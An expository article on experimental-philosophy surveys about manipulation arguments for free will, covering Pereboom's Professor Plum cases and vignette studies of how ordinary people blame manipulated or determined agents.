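# Experimental philosophy of intuitions about manipulated humans and programmed machines

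## What are manipulation arguments, and why ask ordinary people about them?

Manipulation arguments in the philosophy of free will begin with a story about a manipulated agent, someone whose desires, values or choices another agent deliberately produced, and end with a conclusion about people whom nobody has manipulated. The most common example in this literature is Professor Plum, a character invented by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. A team of neuroscientists acts on Plum's brain so that he reasons selfishly about a woman called White. He decides to kill her for his own advantage, and he does. His reasoning works, no impulse overpowers him, and he wants to be moved by the desire he acts on. The question is whether he deserves blame.

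Pereboom expects people to answer no. He argues that anyone who does must also excuse every person whose choices follow inevitably from causes outside that person's control. If the laws of nature are deterministic, that includes everyone. Since the early 2010s, experimental philosophers have asked members of the public about Plum's story and others like it. In *Experimental philosophy and moral responsibility*, Björnsson describes the field as trying to help answer philosophical questions by measuring people's judgments, usually those of non-philosophers.

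### Determinism, responsibility and desert

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna defines it as the claim that a complete statement of the facts at some time in the remote past, together with a complete statement of the laws, entails every fact about what happens afterwards. A person in a deterministic world can still deliberate, and her deliberation may produce her act, though the past and the laws also fix how she deliberates.

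Compatibilists hold that free will and moral responsibility can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilists hold that they cannot. The two sides can argue without knowing whether our world is deterministic, since they disagree about what would follow if it were.

In this debate, "moral responsibility" means what Pereboom calls basic desert. In this sense, a wrongdoer deserves blame just because she did the act, understanding that it was wrong, and not because blaming her would deter others or do her good. Björnsson and Pereboom's *Traditional and Experimental Approaches to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* contrasts this with a forward-looking sense, in which holding people responsible means asking for their reasons, demanding an apology or pressing them to reform. Pereboom thinks determinism threatens only basic desert. Most writers on manipulation use "free will" to mean whatever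 control over one's actions basic desert requires.

### Pereboom's four cases

Compatibilists have proposed several conditions that an act must meet to be free, and Pereboom has Plum meet them in all four cases. The killing is not out of character, and the desire behind it is not irresistible. Plum wants to have the desire that moves him. He responds to reasons, since he would not have decided to kill if he had expected much worse consequences for himself. He can generally regulate his conduct by moral reasons, and he tends to do so when the opposing selfish reasons are weak. The four cases, which appear in full in the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, differ only in the history of Plum's decision.

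In Case 1, the neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states at any time using radio-like technology. Just before he begins to think about White, they press a button that sets off a strongly egoistic process of reasoning, which they know will end in a decision to kill. Without the button press, he would not have been selfish enough to make that decision. In the 2001 version of the case, the scientists produced Plum's every state from moment to moment, and several critics objected that someone controlled in this way is hardly an agent. The newer version is less open to that objection because the scientists press the button only once.

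In Case 2, the neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that his reasoning will often, though not always, be egoistic, and they intend this to lead him to kill in his present circumstances. They do nothing to his brain on the day of the killing. Pereboom carries over the verdict from Case 1 on the ground that the only difference is the longer time between the programming and the act. He thinks it would be unprincipled to excuse Plum if he was programmed a few seconds before the act but blame him if he was programmed decades before.

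In Case 3, Plum acquires the same pattern of reasoning from his community's training instead of from neuroscientists, and the training ends before he is old enough to prevent or change it. This case is much more familiar, since every child grows up under practices they did not choose. A compatibilist who excuses Plum in Case 2 but blames him in Case 3 has to name a difference between the cases that justifies this, and Pereboom maintains that there is none.

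Case 4 is ordinary determinism. Plum has a normal upbringing in a universe where everything follows from past states and the laws of nature. The neural process behind his decision is exactly the same as before, but no other agents manipulate him. Pereboom replies that this difference doesn't matter. If a spontaneously formed machine with no designer had done to Plum what the neuroscientists did, he claims, Plum would still not be responsible, so the involvement of neuroscientists as such cannot be what relieved him of blame. In all four cases, factors beyond Plum's control causally determine his decision to kill, and Pereboom takes this to be the reason Plum is not responsible in any of them.

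### Transferring a verdict and explaining it

That last claim goes further than the steps between the cases, so Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, distinguishes two kinds of manipulation argument. In a direct or transfer argument, manipulated agents are not responsible, and they do not differ in any relevant way from agents in a deterministic world, so agents in a deterministic world are not responsible either. This does not explain why both lack responsibility, and the reason may have nothing to do with determinism. In *The Routledge Companion to Free Will* (2017), Mickelson discusses one candidate that she and Neil Levy have put forward, constitutive luck, which is luck in the traits that make one the kind of person one is. Such luck would undermine responsibility under any laws of nature.

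An explanatory argument fills the gap with the claim that the manipulated agent is not responsible because factors beyond the agent's control determine the action. This is meant to be the best explanation, and it covers ordinary determined agents too. The argument therefore reaches a conclusion about determinism itself, but it depends on an extra claim that opponents can dispute. Alfred Mele disputed it with a small change to Case 2. In his Case 2a, the neuroscientists' program has a tiny chance, every few seconds, of incapacitating Plum, though it never does. The killing Plum commits is no longer determined, yet he seems no more blameworthy than before. If that is right, the intuition in Case 2 was probably not a response to determinism. Mele's own manipulation argument, about an agent designed before birth, leaves out the explanatory step.

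### Hard-line and soft-line replies

De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, label the two premises of the transfer argument No-FR (the manipulated agent is neither free nor responsible) and No-Diff (this agent does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary agents in a deterministic world). A compatibilist has to reject one of them. A hard-line reply rejects No-FR and so denies that the manipulated agent lacks responsibility. A soft-line reply accepts that the agent lacks responsibility but rejects No-Diff, pointing to a relevant difference between this agent and ordinary determined agents. The same philosopher may give a hard-line reply to one story and a soft-line reply to another.

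Soft-line replies are attractive because they preserve the common reaction to Plum. A soft-liner may hold that Plum is excused because of his relation to another agent who wanted him to kill. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues instead that direct manipulation changes the causal process so much that the result is not an exercise of intentional agency at all. The recurring problem with such replies is that the incompatibilist can rewrite the story, for example by removing the manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a kind woman whose values a freak electromagnetic storm transforms overnight, and who wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. Many readers will want to excuse her as well.

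McKenna therefore advises compatibilists to take the hard line wherever they can. He runs Pereboom's cases backwards, starting with Case 4 and stressing that this Plum is much like the rest of us: he can feel remorse, resentment and pride, and he developed morally as healthy people do. McKenna says an open-minded reader should not be sure that this Plum is not responsible, because whether determinism excuses people is the question in dispute. Since Pereboom insists that adjacent cases do not differ in any relevant way, the same uncertainty should carry over to Case 3 and on down to Case 1, where neuroscientists manipulate Plum. McKenna claims to show only that we cannot be sure Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1, not that he is responsible.

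Pereboom replies that the rational attitude to Case 4 is to be undecided but still looking for considerations that would settle it, rather than to be agnostic and regard the matter as closed. Case 1 could be such a consideration. If he is right, McKenna cannot simply carry his agnosticism about Case 4 over to Case 1, but it doesn't follow that the reaction to Case 1 should prevail. That depends largely on how strong the reaction is and where it comes from.

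### Why surveys bear on the argument

Both are partly matters of fact. No-FR rests on a case intuition, the judgment a person is inclined to make about a described case before theorising about it. If most people who read about Plum do not think him blameless, the hard-line reply is much less counterintuitive than philosophers have supposed. No-Diff depends on which features of the case produce the intuition, and the explanatory step depends on this even more. Mickelson grants that it is ultimately an empirical question why a particular story produces a particular intuition in a particular person. An experimenter can vary one feature of the story at a time, such as the presence of a manipulator, and see whether people's judgments change. If they change with a feature that ordinary determined agents lack, soft-liners have a candidate for the difference they need. Experiments can also test an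 error theory, which holds that an intuition comes from a mistake and is therefore weak evidence.

It is less obvious why the opinions of people who have never studied the problem should count. Björnsson considers an argument from numbers. Suppose that each person has only a 55 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and that people err independently. If 61 out of 100 then agree on an answer, the probability that they are right is about 99 per cent, because random errors cancel out while each person's slight tendency to be right adds up. But these conditions are demanding. A confusion that many respondents share does not cancel out, and a question this difficult is likely to produce shared confusions. Cova offers a more modest reason. Philosophers of free will have mostly tried to stay close to the ordinary conception of responsibility, and if ordinary people think that manipulated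 agents are free and responsible, it is unclear why these philosophers should worry about Pereboom's argument.

Björnsson and Pereboom point out that Pereboom expects people's immediate reactions to his four cases to differ between Case 1 and Case 4, and that his challenge is to justify the difference. Survey averages that rise from one case to the next are thus consistent with his position. They suggest that experimenters could test it more directly by asking participants to explain why they judged the cases differently and seeing whether the participants then change their minds.

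### How a vignette study works

The usual method is the vignette study, in which participants read a short story, varied between groups, and rate statements about it. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* reports a typical one. The researchers recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of four stories about a woman called Katie, who kills a Mr Plum. Katie's behaviour is causally determined by her upbringing in two of the stories, and by the past and the laws of nature in the other two. Within each pair, this is true only of Katie in one story and of everyone in the other. Because assignment is random, the groups of readers differ only by chance, so a clear gap in their ratings can be attributed to the stories.

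Participants then rated their agreement with two statements, that Katie is morally responsible for the killing and that she kills of her own free will, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as the neutral midpoint. Next they answered comprehension questions. For example, those who had read that upbringing determines only Katie's actions had to agree that it completely determines hers and disagree that it completely determines most people's. The researchers excluded 127 of the 400 participants for failing these checks or leaving questions unanswered, and analysed the remaining 273. Losing almost a third of the sample is a problem because those who remain may not be typical readers. Passing such checks also doesn't guarantee understanding. Björnsson points out that questions testing for a grasp of determinism tend to repeat the story nearly word for word.

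A story can lower responsibility ratings without leading readers to excuse the agent. In the Katie study, the average across both statements was 5.67 when everyone was in the same position and 4.83 when Katie was alone in hers. That is a clear drop, but 4.83 is still on the "agree" side of the scale, and on average participants in all four groups judged Katie morally responsible. No-FR, as Pereboom uses it, needs readers to judge that the agent is *not* responsible. A study can therefore find a large and reliable effect of manipulation and still give the first premise little support. Patrick Todd has argued that a weaker premise is enough, because it would already trouble compatibilists if manipulation merely reduced responsibility and determinism did the same. How the survey evidence bears on the argument depends on which version of the premise is used.

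The wording of the question is also ambiguous. A participant who agrees that Plum is "morally responsible" may mean that he deserves to suffer blame, or only that it makes sense to confront him and demand that he change. Pereboom himself would say that Plum is responsible in Case 1 if the term weren't explained, because he would have the second, forward-looking sense in mind.

Philosophers have applied the same reasoning to machines, whose designers chose their dispositions much as the neuroscientists chose Plum's. But the starting point is different, because people ordinarily attribute moral responsibility to human beings and not to thermostats or computers, as Björnsson and Pereboom remark.

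## Do ordinary people excuse manipulated agents?

Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, notes that compatibilists and incompatibilists mostly agree that a victim of indoctrination or brainwashing seems unfree, but disagree about why. Members of the public are less uniform in their judgments. They usually rate a manipulated agent as less responsible than one who does the same thing unprompted, but the rating falls far enough to count as an excuse only in some experiments.

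### A hijacking and a compliance drug

The oldest of these experiments are about compulsion more than engineered desires. In *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005) tested the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that responsibility depends on whether a person identifies with an act. Identifying with an act means, roughly, embracing it and the motives behind it, even if one could not have avoided it.

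In one experiment, 72 philosophy students read about a man called Bill, who discovers on holiday that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, hijackers hand Bill a pistol with one bullet and order him to shoot Frank, which he does. Half the students read that Bill had already decided to kill Frank and felt no reluctance. The others read that he had resolved to forgive the couple and fired in horror. The researchers also varied the pressure on him. In the milder version, there are three nervous hijackers, troops have surrounded the plane, and Bill thinks he might be able to overpower them. In the harsher one, four machine guns point at him, and the hijackers will kill Frank and ten other passengers if he refuses. Each student read one of the four resulting versions and rated the statement "Bill is responsible for Frank's death" from 1 to 7. Ratings were higher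 when Bill wanted to kill Frank and when he was under less pressure.

Some philosophers objected that even a man facing machine guns can refuse to shoot. Woolfolk and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 48 students, and added a version in which the hijackers inject Bill with a "compliance drug". When they order him to slap himself, he watches his hand do it. Then, feeling like a puppet, he watches it raise the pistol and fire. The researchers told participants to assume that the drug worked completely. In a third experiment, another 48 students read versions that left out Bill's wishes and rated how free he was to do otherwise. The table gives the mean ratings. The responsibility figures for the two versions without the drug are averages from the first two experiments.

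| | Resistance might work | Machine guns | Compliance drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill is responsible (he wanted to kill Frank) | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Bill is responsible (he did not want to) | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |
| Bill was free to do otherwise | 5.21 | 3.08 | 1.98 |

Even when the drug was moving Bill's arm, readers rated him a full point more responsible if he wanted Frank dead (3.25 versus 2.25). Woolfolk and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary people are not straightforwardly incompatibilist, since the agent's attitude still counted when he had no alternative. But this is a difference in relative ratings, and even the higher rating is below the neutral midpoint of 4. On average, readers did not agree that the drugged Bill was responsible, even when he wanted to kill Frank. The unwilling Bill's rating was also somewhat above the lowest possible, which the researchers attributed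 to some participants' reluctance to use the bottom of the scale.

These figures show the difference between reducing responsibility and removing it. The students in the third experiment gave Bill an average of 6.44 for responsibility in a version without hijackers, in which he buys a handgun and follows Frank through the back streets. The machine guns reduce the willing Bill's rating to 4.81, which is still on the "agree" side of the scale, while the drug reduces it to the "disagree" side. The comparison with 6.44 is loose, because that rating comes from different students at a different university. The drug ratings are also imprecise, since 48 people were split among six versions, or about eight for each.

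The statement participants rated does not include the word "morally", so they could have agreed with it merely because Bill fired the gun. Most of them probably meant more than that, since in the first experiment ratings of Bill's responsibility correlated at 0.78 with a combined measure of whether he was to blame, had acted wrongly and ought to feel guilty.

A bigger limitation is that Bill's situation is almost the reverse of Plum's. The neuroscientists give Plum his selfish reasoning and leave him to act on it, whereas Bill's wish to kill is his own and the drug produces only the movement. The willing Bill has also planned a murder before any hijacker appears. Woolfolk and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been judging him for this private wish, over which he did have control. Their experiments therefore show that people care about an agent's attitude to what he does. They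 don't show how people judge an agent whose attitude somebody else has engineered.

### Pereboom's own cases

In 2010 the philosopher Tamler Sommers complained that experimenters kept testing whether untrained people think free will is compatible with determinism, instead of whether they accept the premises that incompatibilists argue from and expect people to find plausible. Adam Feltz responded in 2013 with two experiments on the Plum cases, using the 2001 version of Pereboom's argument.

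The argument predicts that readers who accept its premises will deny that Plum is responsible in Case 1, where neuroscientists implant his desires, and will find nothing in the three later cases that would make him responsible. Feltz's participants did not respond this way. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, report that the participants' ratings of free will, moral responsibility and blame differed significantly across all four cases. Those differences alone do not refute Pereboom, who expects people's first reactions to vary.

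The overall level of the ratings is a greater problem for him. Feltz suspected that a manipulator's intentions might affect people's judgments for reasons unrelated to determinism, so he also tested stories in which a brain tumour changed the agent. The tumour lowered ratings of responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. According to Cova's summary, participants tended to judge the agents morally responsible once the manipulator's intention was controlled for. Feltz thought this might justify a hard-line reply.

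A defender of the argument could object that a Plum with a tumour is not manipulated, so whether he is responsible has no bearing on the first premise. Pereboom cannot easily make this objection, because he thinks that an undesigned machine would excuse Plum just as well, and a tumour is a more realistic version of such a machine. Philosophers who think that the manipulator makes the difference can make the objection, but they are giving a soft-line reply.

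Feltz also found that participants who scored high on emotional stability, one of the Big Five personality traits, tended to judge manipulated agents freer and more responsible than low scorers did. An average rating for Plum can therefore combine groups who see him differently, and the first premise will seem more obvious to some readers than to others. The correlation doesn't show that emotionally stable people are better judges of responsibility, or that their temperament caused their answers.

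### A good woman made cruel

Taylor and Maranges obtained a very different result in 2020, in three experiments on whether ordinary thinking about responsibility is historical. Historicists hold that two people with the same psychology can differ in responsibility because of how they came to have it. In the same way, a burn from a heating lamp may be indistinguishable from one caused by the sun, but only the second is a sunburn, because the word implies a particular history. On the opposing view, only the agent's psychology at the time of acting matters.

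The experimenters adapted historicists' stories in which psychologists completely reverse someone's character. In the manipulation group, participants read about Sally, who had worked to make herself a good person until psychologists gave her cruel values. In the control group, Sally had become cruel without interference. The two Sallys are near duplicates psychologically when they act, so a non-historicist would expect participants to judge them similarly.

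About 96 per cent of participants held Sally morally responsible when she had not been manipulated, compared with about a third when she had. Without manipulation, 2.9 per cent disagreed that she was responsible and 1 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. With manipulation, 58 per cent disagreed and 9.3 per cent were neutral. Answers about punishment were similar, with 3.9 per cent disagreeing that she deserved it without manipulation and 53.7 per cent with it. The control group was also nearly unanimous when asked whether Sally was responsible in light of her history, with 3.7 per cent disagreeing.

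These percentages also show how responses were distributed, which an average does not. A mean rating of 4 might come from readers who all chose the midpoint, or from a population split between firm blame and firm excuse. A majority of readers excused Sally, a large minority blamed her, and comparatively few were in between.

Taylor and Maranges discuss a weakness in the comparison between the two Sallys. The manipulated Sally had tried hard to be good, while the control Sally had turned bad, and earlier research has found that prior effort and prior character both affect blame. Some of the leniency toward the manipulated Sally may therefore be due to her earlier character and effort. Taylor and Maranges answer that the stories had to differ in this way because they wanted to test the reversals that historicists cite, and a character can change from good to bad only if it was good to begin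 with. The reply is reasonable, but the 58 per cent still measures the effect of the whole story, and the effect of the psychologists' intervention cannot be separated from it.

### Why the majorities differ

Feltz's participants tended to blame the manipulated agent, while most of Sally's readers excused her, so neither result alone represents the public view of manipulation. The stories differ in several ways, including how severely the manipulation interferes with the agent. The hijacking experiments are the most direct evidence that severity matters. The researchers increased it step by step, and ratings fell at each step, although the difference between the milder version and the machine guns was not statistically reliable in the second experiment. At the extreme, the drug controls Bill's body regardless of his wishes. Plum, by contrast, still deliberates and acts on his decision, so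 readers have more reason to treat the killing as his own act.

Severity can't be the whole explanation, because Sally also acts on her own values and more people excuse her. She differs from Plum in having lost her earlier character, which readers can contrast with the cruel woman the psychologists produced. In Case 2, Plum has no earlier character to compare, since the programming begins at the start of his life. In Case 1, the killing is in keeping with his character.

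Taylor and Maranges tested whether people excuse Sally because they think she is no longer the same person. They found that a perceived reduction in free will accounted for the drop in responsibility, and a perceived change in personal identity did not. This rules out one explanation but does little to explain why people excuse her, since someone who already thinks Sally blameless is likely to say that she lacked free will too.

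The wording of the questions probably explains less. In Sally's case, questions about moral responsibility and deserved punishment produced nearly the same result. This matters for Pereboom's argument, which concerns basic desert, because "deserves to be punished" is closer to basic desert than "is responsible for". Feltz asked about blame as well as moral responsibility, so his participants were not confined to a weak sense of "responsible" either. The hijacking studies used the bare word "responsible", the most ambiguous of the three wordings. But none of these experiments used the same questions for both Plum's story and Sally's, so any ranking of the three explanations rests on comparisons between studies with different samples and scales.

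### Consequences for the first premise

Ordinary people do not think that manipulated agents in general lack responsibility. But the incompatibilist needs only one convincing story of a manipulated agent who is not responsible, provided that this agent does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Sally's story comes closest to being convincing, although a third of readers still held her responsible.

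Sally's story makes the second premise harder to defend. People in a deterministic world develop their characters gradually, whereas psychologists replaced Sally's good character with a cruel one. A soft-liner can accept the majority's verdict on Sally and point to this difference. Pereboom designed his cases to remove it, but Feltz found readers inclined to blame the agent in those cases. On the present evidence, then, the stories that best support the first premise also make the second hardest to defend.

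Patrick Todd's weaker premise, that manipulation merely reduces responsibility, has much firmer support. Murray and Lombrozo write that most people rate manipulated agents as less responsible, and Sripada found that readers are more lenient towards a killer whom a scientist raised from infancy to kill. The premise helps an incompatibilist only if determinism has the same effect. Murray and Lombrozo also cite experiments in which most participants agreed that people in a deterministic universe can be free and morally responsible, which suggests that something about manipulation beyond determinism lowers the ratings.

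## Does it matter who does the manipulating, and how many people are affected?

Soft-line replies that point to the manipulator work only if a third party's intentions can affect how much blame an agent deserves. Sceptics answer that if two people face exactly the same circumstances, a third party's intentions cannot make one less blameworthy than the other. It is hard to tell from the Plum cases whether ordinary people agree, because Case 1 and Case 4 differ in more than whether there is a manipulator. A cleaner test keeps the agent's circumstances fixed and varies only the intentions of whoever created those circumstances.

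### A famine made on purpose

*Manipulating morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015) reports five studies built on this idea. In the first, 78 people read about a small Eastern European country in the 1950s whose government wrecks farm machinery and sets fire to food stores, leaving the city without food. Industrial workers hear on the government news channel that a neighbouring village has a surplus, and they raid it, stealing food and killing innocent people. In one version, the government caused the shortage on purpose, as part of a secret plan to use the workers to start a war. In the other, it did the damage by mistake while launching an economic programme, and felt terrible about what followed. The workers don't know the government's motives in either version, so they face the same hunger and have the same options.

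Readers blamed the workers less when the famine was deliberate. Average agreement that the workers "should be blamed" was 4.35 for the deliberate famine and 5.32 for the accidental one. Blame for the government was higher when the famine was deliberate, at 6.27 compared with 5.05.

The two governments differ in motive as well as in what they intended for the workers, since one wants revenge and the other prosperity. In a second study, with 334 participants, Phillips and Shaw therefore used the plotting government in both versions and varied only whether the workers did what it had planned. The workers raided either the Shaki village, as the government intended, or the Nobi village on the opposite side of the country. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for the planned raid (3.89) than for the unplanned one (4.27), and blamed the government about equally in both cases (6.05 and 6.01).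 The difference in blame for the workers is small and may have another explanation. In both versions the workers hear that Shaki has the surplus, so if they attack Nobi, their victims may have no food to spare. Readers may have found that harder to excuse, whatever the government intended.

### Did the government make them do it?

Phillips and Shaw think the government's intention changes how readers understand the causes of the raid. If the government wanted the workers to attack and they did, readers see it as having made them do it, and people tend to blame an agent less for what someone else made the agent do. To test this, the researchers gave the famine story to another 123 people and asked how far they agreed that the government made the workers attack, that it caused the attack, and that the workers attacked because of it. Average agreement was 5.02 for the deliberate famine and 3.98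 for the accidental one.

They then ran a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one variable affects another through a third. The government's intention lowered blame for the workers by 0.85 points. Once they adjusted for how strongly each reader thought the government had caused the attack, the difference fell to 0.58. On this estimate, causal judgments account for about a third of the effect.

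A rival explanation is that people have a fixed amount of blame to assign, so a government that behaves badly leaves less for the workers. Phillips and Shaw tested this with 189 participants and then another 405, adding three new pairs of stories to the famine. In both studies, causal judgments explained the reduction in blame, but judgments of how badly the third party had behaved did not. In the larger study, adjusting for causal judgments reduced the difference in blame from 0.73 to 0.26, and the remainder was not statistically reliable. A final study, with 300 people, addressed the possibility that readers imagine a deliberate famine as a worse one. Participants agreed equally that the agent's situation caused the act whether or not the third party had acted on purpose, but they agreed much more that the third party had *made* the agent do it when the third party had acted on purpose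 (5.27 versus 3.51).

These results show that intention changes both blame and causal judgments, but they are less clear about which changes first. In the three later studies, participants rated the agent's blame before they answered any causal question, so giving a lenient rating could have made them more willing to agree that the third party was controlling the agent. In the study of 123 people, the researchers tested whether blame changes first, but rejected that order because its confidence interval, from −0.002 to 0.328, included zero. The interval for their preferred order, from −0.608 to −0.007, only just excluded zero. Because one interval barely includes zero and the other barely excludes it, the results give little reason to prefer either order.

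The third party's intention also seems to matter only when it is aimed at the agent's action. In an earlier experiment by Lagnado and Channon, a wife gives her sick husband an overdose and calls an ambulance, the ambulance centre ignores the call, and he dies. Readers did not blame the centre less when the overdose was deliberate. Phillips and Shaw point out that the wife wanted her husband dead but had no plan for the centre to ignore her. They expect the same pattern in entrapment cases, where jurors may blame a defendant less if the police created a temptation in order to produce the crime than if they created it inadvertently.

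A soft-liner can take some encouragement from this, since readers do respond to a feature that ordinary determined agents lack. But readers still blamed the workers considerably. The government also changed only the workers' circumstances and left them to act on their own desires, whereas the neuroscientists in Plum's story change how he reasons.

### One chain of events, seven experiments

Murray and Lombrozo tried to separate these features. Their seven experiments all used six stories in which one person or thing prompts a second to act, and the second's action kills somebody. In the story set in Manhattan, Cedric is having breakfast outdoors opposite a businessman and his dog. A tourist who dislikes New Yorkers drops a pill from the top of a skyscraper into a cup of coffee at their table. The pill makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone. He deliberately knocks the table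 over, and Cedric falls backwards, hits his head and dies, as the tourist foresaw. In the mildest version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the splash startles the dog, which knocks the table over.

Between these extremes, the researchers added one feature at a time. Each experiment had 480 participants after the researchers excluded between 121 and 202 people, mostly for failing a comprehension question or having a repeated IP address. Participants rated how far each cause was morally responsible, exercised free will, deserved blame and caused the death, and the researchers averaged the four answers. The table gives the average rating of the second person, the businessman in the Manhattan story, across all six stories. In the first experiment, full manipulation by a human being replaces an animal, an object or a robot. Each later experiment adds the listed feature to the first cause.

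| Experiment | Feature of the first cause | The second person | Rating without the feature | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full manipulation | intends the death | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| 2 | Is a human being | acts by accident | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| 3 | Acts on purpose | acts on purpose, foreseeing nothing | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| 4 | Foresees the second person's action | foresees the death | 3.92 | 4.20 |
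| 5 | Intends the second person's action | intends the death | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| 6 | Intends the death too | intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| 7 | Goes round the second person's reasoning | intends the death | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The differences in Experiments 2 to 4 were not statistically reliable. The businessman's rating did not clearly change when a human being had started the chain of events, had done so on purpose, or had foreseen how he would react. The rating fell reliably, but by well under a point, when that person intended the businessman's action or intended it to kill Cedric.

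Experiment 7 produced a much larger drop. In both versions, the tourist wants Cedric dead and uses the businessman to kill him. In one, the tourist drops a nut, knowing that this businessman would rather kill somebody than be scalded. In the other, the tourist drops the pill, which produces the desire to kill without involving the businessman's deliberation. The average fell below the neutral midpoint of 4 only with the pill. On the free-will question alone, the average was 5.23 with the nut and 2.78 with the pill. Murray and Lombrozo found a similar pattern in Feltz's earlier results, where the average fell below the midpoint only when an intentional manipulator implanted Plum's desires directly.

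Readers also learn different things about the businessman from the nut and pill stories. A man who would rather kill than be scalded is already a terrible person, while the pill story doesn't indicate what he was like before. Some of the 1.8-point gap may therefore reflect readers' dislike of the first man as well as their leniency towards the second.

Murray and Lombrozo also found that the second person's intentions can affect ratings of the first. In Experiment 5 the tourist was rated 5.43 when the businessman merely foresaw the death and 4.95 when he intended it, although nothing the businessman does can affect the tourist's earlier decision. Two people who share a bad outcome apparently reduce each other's responsibility, even when neither manipulates the other. When the researchers compared the two effects in each experiment, the first person's effect on the second was reliably larger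 than the reverse only in Experiments 1 and 7, where the manipulator bypasses the second person's reasoning. The modest effects of intention in Experiments 5 and 6, and perhaps those in the famine studies, may thus have little to do with manipulation in particular.

### If the businessman had been a gentler man

Murray and Lombrozo explain the pattern by proposing that people hold someone responsible for an outcome to the extent that it depends on that person's mind, and would still depend on it across a range of slightly different circumstances. Intentions make this dependence more robust. If Romeo intends to reach Juliet and finds a wall in his way, he will look for another route, whereas a man who is merely drifting towards her will stop at the wall.

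In the version with the nut, a gentler businessman would have put up with the scald when the nut fell and the coffee splashed him, or jumped clear without meaning any harm, and Cedric would very probably have lived. The death therefore depended on what the businessman was like. In the version with the pill, the drug in the coffee would have made even the gentler man desperately want to kill someone, so he would still have knocked the table over and Cedric would still have died. Cedric would have been saved if the tourist had been different, because a tourist who liked New Yorkers would not have dropped the pill.

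Even in the version with the pill, the businessman kills because he wants to, and if he lacked that desire, Cedric would live. The account therefore has to concern his normal states of mind, the ones the drug did not put there, as Murray and Lombrozo say. Their explanation works well for an adult whose settled outlook somebody overrides, but its implications are less clear for Plum in Case 2, who has no earlier outlook to override.

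The researchers argue that these results pose a dilemma for the manipulation argument. If the manipulator changes only the agent's surroundings, participants hold the agent responsible, so the first premise fails. If the manipulator bypasses the agent's reasoning, participants do excuse the agent, but the second premise fails because determinism alone does not stop an agent's actions from depending on the agent's mind. For example, in a deterministic world without drugs or implants, the businessman would still have let Cedric live if he had been gentler.

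An incompatibilist can accept all the ratings and dispute what explains them. Björnsson sketches such a reply in *Outsourcing the deep self*. People in these cases may be excused because the interference undermines our sense of them as the ultimate source of their acts. If so, the drug only removes in a more obvious way something that determinism removes from everybody. The seven experiments don't rule this out, because none of them asked participants about ultimate sources.

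### An infection instead of a manipulator

If people excuse a manipulated agent because somebody is behind the act, they should be less willing to excuse an agent changed in the same way by a natural process. In *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect*, Latham and Tierney mention a contrary finding from work Björnsson then had in preparation, in which an infection with no agent behind it lowered attributions of free will and responsibility as much as a manipulator did.

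If an infection excuses agents as well as a manipulator does, the manipulator-based explanation is wrong about how people judge in its strong form, on which people excuse manipulated agents *only* because of the manipulator. A weaker form, on which another agent's intention can lower blame, could still be true. In the famine studies, nothing bypassed the workers' reasoning, yet changing the government's intention still lowered the blame the workers received.

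Both results make sense if people have more than one reason for leniency. An infection that alters what somebody wants bypasses the person's own deliberation, much as the tourist's pill does. Murray and Lombrozo never tested a case where this happens without a human manipulator. In their stories, animals and objects only set off a reaction, and a human being arranges anything that bypasses the second person's reasoning. Björnsson's infection is a case of the untested kind, and the result is what one would expect if the method of interference matters more to people than whether anybody chose it.

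The result is weak evidence, however. Latham and Tierney report it in one sentence without figures, so the sample size is unclear, and a small study can easily miss a real difference between two conditions. The result also seems to conflict with Feltz's finding that a brain tumour excused the agent less than a manipulator did. A tumour and an infection are both medical conditions that nobody intended, so the disagreement must come from something else in the stories or the samples.

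### Katie alone, or everyone

Latham and Tierney suspected that philosophers on both sides had overlooked a simpler difference between Pereboom's cases, the number of people affected. Plum is the only person said to be manipulated, and Cases 2 and 3 introduce him as someone unlike ordinary human beings, whereas the determinism in Case 4 applies to everybody. Latham and Tierney call manipulation or determinism "existential" if it affects at least one person but not everyone, and "universal" if it affects everyone. They predicted that people would be more lenient in the existential case.

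They designed the experiment on Katie to test this. Its overall averages combine ratings of responsibility and of free will, which the table separates.

| What determines Katie's acts | Agree she is responsible | Agree she acted of her own free will | Mean, responsibility | Mean, free will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past and laws, Katie alone | 62.3% | 44.3% | 4.97 | 4.34 |
| Past and laws, everyone | 91.9% | 78.3% | 5.69 | 5.45 |
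| Upbringing, Katie alone | 75.7% | 54.3% | 5.41 | 4.60 |
| Upbringing, everyone | 89.7% | 92.7% | 5.82 | 5.72 |

The number of people affected clearly influenced judgments, and it influenced judgments of free will more than judgments of responsibility. Judgments did not differ significantly between the stories about upbringing, which stand for manipulation, and those about the past and the laws of nature.

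Latham and Tierney think this counts against both of the usual explanations. If people excused agents because factors beyond their control determine what they do, it should not matter whether such factors also determine what the neighbours do. If people excused agents because of the manipulator, Katie should have received lower ratings in the stories about upbringing than in the others. Pereboom could avoid the problem by describing a world in which everyone has been manipulated, which would also make his cases more like universal determinism. But he would then lose the verdict he needs, that the manipulated agent is not responsible, since nine out of ten readers held Katie responsible when upbringing determined everyone's actions, and none disagreed.

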